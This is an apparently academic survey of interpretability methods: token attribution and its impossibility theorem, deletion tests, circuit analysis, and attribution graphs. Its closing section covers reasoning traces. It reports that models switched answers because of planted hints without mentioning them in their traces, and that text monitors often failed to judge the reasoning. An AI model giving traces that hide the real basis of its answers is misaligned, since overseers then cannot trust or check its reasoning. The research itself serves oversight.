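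Averaged token scores identify words but not the property the model derives from them. High scores for "dull" and "tedious" could come from a model that tracks the reviewer's opinion or from one that counts unpleasant words. A probe identifies a property, but doesn't show which words produced it. One can combine the two methods by using the probe's score as $F$ and attributing it to the input tokens. This shows which words affect the probe's score, but not whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

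### The impossibility theorem

A word with a score of 0 can still affect the output. The model in the example gives "The film was not good" an output of −2, and so does a second model whose output is $-2\cdot\text{not}$, a shortcut that ignores "good". Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also give both models the same scores, −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". But deleting "good" changes the first model's output from −2 to 0 and doesn't change the second's.

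Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods have this problem very generally. They imagine a user who sees only the scores for an input $x$ and wants to know how the model behaves when feature $j$ changes slightly. For instance, the user might have to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. They measure success with two quantities. Specificity is the probability that the user answers "rises" when that is true, for whichever such model makes this probability lowest. Sensitivity is the same for "falls". The theorem says that for every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its scores,

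$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0, so both reach this limit. This is what the paper means by "no better than random guessing".

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously near $x$, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the user can't rule out models that behave in any given way near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

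A model with one feature shows why the result holds. If $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. The score is 1 for a model whose output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline through 1 at $x = 1$, and also for one whose output rises from 0 to 2 halfway and then falls through 1 at $x = 1$. Increasing the feature from there raises the first output but lowers the second. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because in a model without interactions each feature's score depends only on its own function.

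Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks. The simplest is describing the model's behaviour very close to $x$. The second is recourse, such as telling a loan applicant whether to raise or lower some feature to improve the chance of approval. The third is checking whether the output depends on a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Plain gradients are not complete, and for small enough changes they perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from models that aren't.

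The theorem shows that these methods can fail on some models, not that they fail on every model. Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, so the limit could apply even to a method that misled users about only one pair of models. On linear models, the scores are correct. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. A method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but that doesn't guarantee that it answers the user's question.

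Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the effect on the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a common implementation of Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was near chance. The failures therefore occur in trained networks as well as in artificial examples. However, none of these networks was a language model, and the experiments changed numbers slightly rather than removing words.

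Their advice is to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. To learn whether an output depends on one feature, a user can try $n$ random values of it. If the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, the sensitivity of this test for a change of $\varepsilon$ in the output within a range $\delta$ of the feature is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and its specificity is 1. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and for ten features the paper estimates about 20,000 queries.

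The formal theorem doesn't cover the two sentiment models above, because each word has only two values, present or absent. The advice still suits them well. To find out whether "good" matters, one can delete it and run the model once. For a global claim about negation, one can delete "not" from several hundred reviews and count how often the answer changes, which is easier to interpret than an average attribution score.

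### Deletion and insertion tests

If different methods give different scores, researchers need some way to choose between them. The usual deletion test removes tokens from the highest score to the lowest and tracks the probability of the original answer. A faster fall, and so a smaller area under the curve, counts in the method's favour. An insertion test starts from an empty text and adds the tokens in the same order, so there a larger area is better. Two related measures look at a fixed set $T$ of top-scoring tokens:

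$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T \text{ alone})$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the example, the probability of "negative" is 0.88. If $T$ contains only "not", deleting it lowers the probability to 0.12, so comprehensiveness is 0.76. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.5, so sufficiency is 0.38, which is rather poor because the prediction depends on both words.

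These tests favour methods that also work by deletion, and, as with all ablations, the damaged text can itself disturb the model. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could think of no test that separated this effect from faults in the model or the attribution method. The impossibility theorem shows that axioms don't settle the matter either. More recently, researchers have tested attribution on models that follow a known rule.

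*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids leaving a hole in the text. It compares the probability of the response $r$ given the full prompt with an average over the tokens $t$ that could stand at position $i$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_t P(r \mid \text{prompt with } t \text{ at } i)\; P(t \text{ at } i \mid \text{rest of prompt})}$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2 to "not" and 0.8 to "really" before "good", and that "really good" gives "negative" a probability of 0.12. The average in the denominator is then 0.27, and the score for "not" is $\log(0.88/0.27) \approx 1.2$. In one experiment, part of the word "Passage", which introduced a short text, had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" led Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give a more coherent answer, so the score helped identify a useful change. The study covers only seven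 prompts and eight models with under two billion parameters.

Soft-NS and Soft-NC are another attempt to soften deletion, but they have a more serious flaw. Both scale each token's score to lie between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with that probability, sets the others to zero and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Soft-NC removes each token with that probability, and a larger change in the output is better. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the expected number of words Soft-NS keeps is the sum of the scores. If a method gives every word in a five-word review a score of 0.8, Soft-NS keeps four of them on average. If another method gives 0.9 to "not", 0.1 to "good" and 0 to the rest, it keeps one. The first method will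 probably preserve the output better, although it doesn't identify any word as more important than the others.

They found this effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Scores | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan's method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |

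Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, but not on Soft-NC. There they got 0.005, the same as Integrated Gradients, while plain gradients got 0.006.

Huang and Chan's correction raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compared the areas under the curves. On the corrected Soft-NS, random scores had the lowest average in both models they tested. But on the corrected Soft-NC, random scores still had a higher average than several established methods, and they did best of all on short film-review sentences in one model. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether this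 was because the models need a lot of context or because the methods often rank the wrong words highest.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines attention, the effect of masking a token, and second derivatives, which can detect influence where the gradient is zero. On one dataset with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3 on the original Soft-NC, while the best competitor scored 2.05. Part of that lead could come from the size of HETA's attribution scores rather than their accuracy, but Huang and Chan didn't test this method.

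Pramanik and colleagues also measured the share of the total score that fell on the relevant half of a text, minus the share on the irrelevant half. Their method again did best, with values of up to 5.10. But they state that the scores add up to 1, so this measure can't exceed 1 for a method without negative scores, and the published values must be on some other scale. Their second derivatives probably don't capture interactions between words, because the formula uses only those within a single token's embedding. In the example, these are zero for "not" and "good", and the interaction appears only in the mixed derivative, which is −4. The masking step could still detect the interaction.

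### Attribution through generated reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, each token it generates has a set of attribution scores for all earlier tokens, including those it generated itself. A common simplification is to combine the scores of the prompt tokens and drop those of the generated tokens. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), for example, averages prompt scores over all generated tokens and leaves the scores of the generated tokens to future work.

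Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that counting only direct influence misses the influence that passes through intermediate steps. Suppose the model writes "'Not' reverses 'good'" and then answers "negative". The answer's direct scores might be 0.2 for "not", 0 for "good" and 0.8 for the written sentence, which itself depends equally on "not" and "good". Including the influence that passes through the sentence gives "not" a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and "good" a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

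Their method, CAGE, does this for all paths. It takes scores from any existing attribution method, sets negative ones to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ contains direct influence, $A^2$ influence through one intermediate token, and so on. Walker and Ewetz call this structure an attribution graph, but it connects pieces of text, unlike the graphs of internal features that Ameisen and colleagues draw.

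CAGE was tested on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, scoring whole sentences to save computation. The first experiment inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured what share of the relevant sentences received roughly equal credit. CAGE improved on direct influence in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The measure probably favours CAGE somewhat, because following many paths tends to even out the scores. The measure also assumes that the model used every sentence the problem requires.

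The deletion tests are stronger evidence. On the arithmetic problems, CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average. For example, with a simple deletion method and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CAGE reduced the area under the curve from 0.285 to 0.221. It also did better in all 40 comparisons for the two larger models on the other two datasets, by 11% on average. Prompt sentences that act only through the reasoning seem to affect the output, and direct scores underrate them.

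CAGE's assumptions limit what its paths can show. It assumes that influence adds up linearly, which isn't true inside a transformer. It also sets negative scores to zero, so it ignores any word that made a later step less likely. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing these constraints made the results worse, so they are practical compromises rather than claims about how the model works. The paths are also hard to summarise over many inputs, because a model can write different reasoning each time it receives the same prompt. One can average the final scores for the prompt words, but the average can hide interactions between words and loses the intermediate steps that CAGE was designed to recover.

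## Circuit analysis and how far a circuit generalises

Token attribution scores the words "not" and "good", but it doesn't show where in the network the model combines them. Circuit analysis looks for the components that combine them and the connections between those components. Most of its methods build on activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Activation patching

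The reviews "The film was not good" and "The film was very good" have the same number of tokens, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Suppose the score $M$, the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative", is −2 for "not good" and 2 for "very good".

To test one attention head, a researcher runs the model on "very good" and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on "not good", replaces the head's output with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the score rises from −2 to 1.4, the head restores 85% of the difference between the two reviews:

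$$\frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{not good})}{M(\text{very good}) - M(\text{not good})} = \frac{1.4-(-2)}{2-(-2)} = 0.85$$

The percentages restored by patching different components need not add up to 100%. If an earlier head supplies the information that this head passes on, patching the earlier head might restore 85% too. Barez and colleagues also warn that the ratio can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it can become very large when the two prompts have nearly the same score.

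The second prompt determines which components the experiment identifies. A head that detects that the text is a film review has about the same output in both runs, so patching it changes little. If the second review were "The film was not bad", the experiment would identify components that process the adjective instead of the negation.

The effect of a patch also depends on its direction. Suppose two heads both carry the negation, and either is enough to make the answer negative. Copying one head's output from "very good" into "not good" removes that head's signal, but the answer does not change because the other head still carries the negation. A researcher who only removed signals, one head at a time, would therefore miss both heads. Copying one head's output in the opposite direction adds the signal and turns the answer negative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues,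 2026) describes removing a signal as a test of whether a component is necessary, and adding it as a test of whether the component is sufficient.

### From components to a circuit

A circuit also includes the connections between components. Path patching tests the connection from one component to another by changing only what the second receives from the first. Everything else that reads the first component still gets its normal output. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in the model, too many to test by hand in practice.

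ACDC, the automatic search algorithm, starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each connection and deletes it if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that estimates the effect of each connection from a gradient:

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot (h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{altered}})$$

Here $h$ is the activation carried by the connection, and the two values come from the original prompt and an altered one. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every connection. Like other gradient methods, this one can be wrong when the change is large or when connections interact.

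The best-known circuit, for the prompt in which John gives a drink to Mary, predates these algorithms. Wang and colleagues identified it in GPT-2 small in 2022, using the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as the score. They found that some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

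Unlike a probe or a token score, this explanation gives an algorithm as well as a location. But when the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads that had been mostly inactive took over, so the ablation understated how much the name movers normally contribute.

Barez and colleagues report that small circuits are rarely both necessary for a behaviour and sufficient to reproduce it, and that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite later work in which the circuit from GPT-2 small did well on average but failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

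### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A circuit made of heads and MLPs still leaves a lot unexplained, because a single MLP can do many things at once. A transcoder breaks an MLP's work into simpler pieces. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing an activation, it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input $h$:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx \sum_i z_i d_i + b$$

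Each feature $i$ responds to one pattern in the input with strength $z_i$ and adds a multiple of the direction $d_i$ to the output. For the review, one feature might respond to negated praise and add a direction that raises the logit of "negative".

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MLP}}_{k} = \sum_{\ell \le k} W^{\ell \to k} z_\ell + b_k$$

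*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate transcoders would tend to relearn the same feature in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the feature once, which makes the resulting circuit easier to read.

In Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs, a cross-layer transcoder is the substitute for the MLPs. The method keeps the model's attention, but fixes the attention weights and the normalisation at their values for the prompt. The path from one feature to the next is then linear, so its strength has a simple formula:

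$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \; r_t^{\top} J_\ell \, w_s^{\ell}$$

The source feature $s$ has activation $z_s$ and writes the vector $w_s^\ell$ at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how attention and the residual stream carry that vector to the position of the target feature $t$, and $r_t$ is the direction to which the target responds. If a feature for "not" has an activation of 0.8 and contributes 2.5 per unit of activation to the feature for negated praise, the connection between them has a strength of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. The graph ends at the logit the researcher wants to explain.

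A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. Palit and colleagues keep the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the target, and the connections that account for 95% of what remains.

The graph can show that information moved from "not" to "good", but it can't explain why the head attended to "not", because the attention weights are fixed. The transcoder only approximates the MLPs, so a step in the graph may be missing from the original model or work differently there.

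### One prompt or a whole task

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while the circuit for Mary and John describes a task. To find a circuit for a task, researchers usually average each component's effect over a dataset. As with token scores, averaging can hide differences between inputs.

Barez and colleagues suggest measuring coverage as well, which is the share of inputs on which the components $S$ have a meaningful effect:

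$$\text{Coverage} = P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(|s_S(x)| \ge \tau\big)$$

Here $s_S(x)$ is the effect of ablating or patching the components on input $x$, and $\tau$ is the smallest effect that counts. This has the same form as the definition of a global claim, with $1-\varepsilon$ as the required coverage. A task circuit with 95% coverage on new reviews would support a claim about reviews of that kind. A high average effect is not enough on its own, because a few large effects could produce it.

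A graph for one prompt can support a global claim only if the same features or components also matter on many other prompts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested this on small groups of neurons, using questions that required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to its capital. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a run on the first step alone, where the answer in this example was "France".

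In three models with one to two billion parameters, the patch made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Patching the chosen neurons also worked when Yavuz rephrased the question, but the effect was much weaker on other two-step questions. These results support a claim about how the model answers one question in several wordings, but not about how it answers two-step questions in general.

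These neurons may not carry the intermediate answer either. Activations from an unrelated question also substantially reduced the model's preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "France".

### How many circuits a behaviour has

Researchers often speak as if each task had only one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

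They ran every possible subnetwork of a tiny network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the threshold for reading its activation as "true" is between 0 and 1, and AND if the threshold is between 1 and 2. Each of the 85 circuits had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

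Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. All passed a strict test, in which changing a variable in the algorithm always had to have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks but also has far more to learn, so these experiments don't settle how many explanations to expect for one.

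*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. After finding one circuit, the researchers repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name every time when the researchers set all other connections to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits.

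The paper concludes that the model has several largely separate mechanisms for the task, but some of its results point to a shared core. The two circuits share 96 connections, roughly twice the 46 or so expected by chance for circuits of this size. Removing the first circuit also reduced accuracy to 46%, even though more than nine-tenths of the second circuit remained. This suggests that the second circuit depends heavily on the connections it shares with the first.

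The researchers then ran the search 20 times. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, but a circuit of just those 11 produced the right name for over 90% of prompts. Three of them form a path from the input, through the first MLP and a head in a late layer, to the output. This path alone had an accuracy of 86.7%. When the researchers excluded these three connections from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

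After splitting the prompts by the order of the names, they did find good circuits without the three connections. One circuit handled prompts that begin with "Mary and John", where John gives the drink, and another handled prompts that begin with "John and Mary". So whether the core is essential depends on whether these count as one task or two, which is a choice about $\mathcal{D}$, the range of inputs the explanation is supposed to cover.

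Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial confidence was lower, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

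### Whether the alternatives are interchangeable

Two circuits can share few connections and still be versions of the same mechanism. If a model sends the same information along several parallel routes, a search algorithm may keep one route in one run and another in the next.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models read a series of words, later read its first five words again, and then had to produce the word that had originally followed them. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits.

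In the largest model, most of the apparent difference between circuits for rare and common words came from the search used to find them. Circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by 37% on average, and circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency overlapped by only 39%. Connections found at only one frequency also helped at the others. When the researchers added these connections to a core that all the circuits shared, accuracy at the other frequencies improved by 81–97% as much as at the original one across the five models, while random connections hardly helped. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the full circuits' performance.

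As a check, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The same procedure showed that these models used different components for the two rules, so it can detect separate mechanisms, at least when the difference is this large.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable in every test. In the largest model, circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rare words, while circuits for rare words were 92% accurate on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits for rare words being larger.

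Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. To test whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model, Mahale varied the search method, the ablation, the measure of success and other choices, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones.

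Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. But even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in whether they located the behaviour mainly in early, middle or late layers.

Mahale then checked whether the circuits gave correct answers to the same prompts. Raw agreement can be misleading here. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

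$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Small circuits account for part of this result. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and these chose the right name about half the time, no better than guessing. They don't explain the behaviour, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. However, kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes at which the circuits were about 95% accurate, because different circuits made their few mistakes on different prompts.

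The same may be true of the Pythia circuits. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues present this as evidence that the circuits are equivalent. But their average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, so we would expect 79–92% agreement even if the circuits' mistakes were unrelated.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly show that circuits with different connections can reach similar accuracy under changed conditions, while Mahale shows that circuits can fail on different prompts. Similar accuracy is enough to support a claim about which components can perform a task, but not to explain individual answers, because a circuit that fails on a prompt the full model gets right can't fully explain the model's answer to that prompt.

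Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that explanations aren't unique. Any circuit that works may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a model, but finding out how the model computes its answers is harder. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem, because a slightly larger one could be just as accurate a description. Connections that recur across many searches are better evidence about the model than any single circuit, though the search method could favour the same connections each time.

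### The effect of the ablation method

To test a circuit, a researcher has to replace the activations of the components outside it. Replacing them with zeros can give the opposite result from replacing them with activations from another prompt.

Yavuz showed this by asking Qwen3-0.6B which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect generalised to ten new questions, where the reduction was 24%. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed.

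The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of only 0.12. Setting them to zero removes a roughly constant signal that the model needs, but no information about a particular country. The effect probably carried over to new questions so well because it did not depend on their content.

Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on a component having its usual level of activity. Replacing the component's activations with those from another prompt tests whether the output depends on information that differs between the prompts. Only the second test would show that these neurons help the model identify the right capital.

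The choice of ablation method also affects circuit size. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, with the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of 353 connections when it replaced activations with those from altered prompts and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation method and replacement prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size. Agreeing on one ablation method reduced the share of pairs with different descriptions only from 73% to 70%, while agreeing on the measure of success reduced it to 59%.

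Researchers also have to decide which connections to leave intact. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. For the core shared by all conditions in the largest Pythia model, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy from about 12% to 97%. A high score can therefore come largely from connections outside the proposed circuit.

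### Tracing a probe's score

Most attribution graphs explain why a model produced a particular token. Palit and colleagues point out that these graphs can leave out concepts that the model encodes but doesn't express. If a harassment report quotes an insult and the model continues with the neutral word "removed", a graph for that word may not show how the model recognised the insult.

Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, keeps the same procedure but changes the target from a next-token logit to a linear probe's score at the last token of the prompt. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for positive and negative examples, scaled to length 1. The resulting graph shows which features made the probe's score high or low for that prompt.

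This allows a direct comparison between what a probe reads and what drives the output. For each prompt, the researchers drew one graph for the probe's score and one for the next token. They then ablated the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the output graph, or in both. They used 50 prompts per concept, with these results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Ablated features | Toxicity score | Tokens changed | Truthfulness score | Tokens changed |
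|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, ablating about 190 features from the probe's graph cut the score by more than half without changing the most likely next token in any prompt. Ablating about 350 features from the output graph changed that token in every prompt but barely changed the score. The results for sentiment were similar. This is good evidence that a model can compute something a probe detects without relying on it to predict the next word.

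Palit and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that the circuits for encoding and output are causally non-overlapping. The two toxicity graphs shared about 166 features, nearly half of those in the probe's graph, and ablating them lowered the probe's score and changed 38% of the tokens. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for most of the probe's score, and ablating even the features found only in the probe's graph changed a quarter of the tokens. This fits Tiwari and colleagues' earlier finding that ablating features behind a truth probe can change a model's answers.

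Part of the separation also follows from how the researchers chose the features. A feature is missing from the output graph because the method estimated that it had little effect on the output, so removing it should rarely change the next token. Features in layers after the probe can't affect its score. The truthfulness probe reads layer 14, and the model has 11 more layers. If many of the features found only in the output graph lie in those layers, removing those features could not have changed the score. The study also has no comparison with randomly chosen features, so it doesn't show how much damage any ablation of this size would do.

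Looking only at the next token is also a narrow test of whether the model uses a concept, since the same model might rely on its encoding of toxicity if someone asked it to moderate the text. The toxicity result therefore supports a claim about how the model continues these prompts, but not the broader claim that it never uses the concept.

The evidence from Llama-3.2-1B is weaker. For toxicity, ablating the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10 and changed no tokens, while ablating those found only in the output graph changed every token and left the score at 0.43. But ablating the shared features raised the score to 0.67. For sentiment, ablating the features found only in the probe's graph moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. The paper describes this as a reduction in magnitude, although the new score is about five times as far from zero.

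The truthfulness probe in Llama was right only 55.2% of the time, which is close to guessing. Only about 11 features were unique to its graph, and removing them left the score at 0.11. This result is very weak evidence about how the model encodes truth, because the probe had found barely any signal to trace.

The graphs are more informative about what the probes detect. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences, and argue that this forces it to detect harmful intent instead of keywords. But the two features that contribute most to the score in Gemma are in the first layer. One responds to insults about intelligence, and the other to swear words and slurs. The cleaned-up sentences lack such words, so the probe may mostly be detecting vocabulary, which could not be inferred from its 90% accuracy.

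Each of the two features appeared in the graphs of roughly half of the 100 prompts. Graphs for single prompts can begin to support a global claim by showing that the same features recur across a sample and predict the result. For toxicity, the features active in a prompt predicted the probe's score fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.86 at every layer. For sentiment, they explained at most 23% of the variation. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of the 100 prompts and was about equally active in positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects that a text is a film review rather than whether the reviewer liked the film.

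## Reasoning traces as explanations

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. The trace becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer, whereas an explanation that a user requests afterwards (for example, by asking "Why did you call this review negative?") comes too late to do so.

The trace also differs from the answer text. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted misleading hints in exam questions and searched the traces and answer texts for keywords that referred to the hints. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts. Someone who reads only the answer text can therefore miss a reason that the trace contains.

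Many researchers treat traces as explanations without testing them. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed papers that use chain of thought and found that about a quarter present it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 38%.

### Faithful, causally needed and monitorable

Someone who calls a trace a good explanation might be making any of three claims:

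- The trace is faithful: it matches the process that produced the answer.
- The trace is causally needed: without it, or with a different one, the model would have answered differently.
- The trace is monitorable: a reader can predict the behaviour of interest from it.

Suppose a model treats any "not" as a sign of a negative review, but writes the trace "'Not' reverses 'good', so the review is negative." The trace is unfaithful because it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. It is also unnecessary if the model would have answered "negative" without it. A reader can still predict the answer from the trace.

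Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers have to test these claims separately. In one study, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Interventions on its activations gave some evidence that the model used the information in its reasoning trace. The researchers also asked three text monitors (language models that classify another model's text) to judge whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The monitors saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict was right in 42% of the 59 cases, while always choosing "correct" would have been right in 53%. In one case, the monitors accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null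 character.

In the other study, a false endorsement by an expert changed some of the model's answers. A text monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases as changed or unchanged. But seven attempts to locate the mechanism in the activations failed, so nobody knows whether the traces were faithful, even though 73% of them mentioned the expert. Li and colleagues point out that the monitor didn't need the traces. It had access to the correct answers, and a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

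The security study is more informative because it shows that a monitor can fail because it lacks skill rather than information. Neither study includes traces that the researchers could confirm as faithful or unfaithful. The studies therefore show that there can be evidence for one claim without evidence for another, but not that these models had one property without the other.

### Adding a hint

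The most common test of faithfulness goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as suggested answers, and found that these influenced models whose traces never mentioned them. In the current form of the test, a researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

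In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The main judge, another language model, classified 69.7% of the traces for these answers as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, it was only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, compared with 79.4% when the hint was that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

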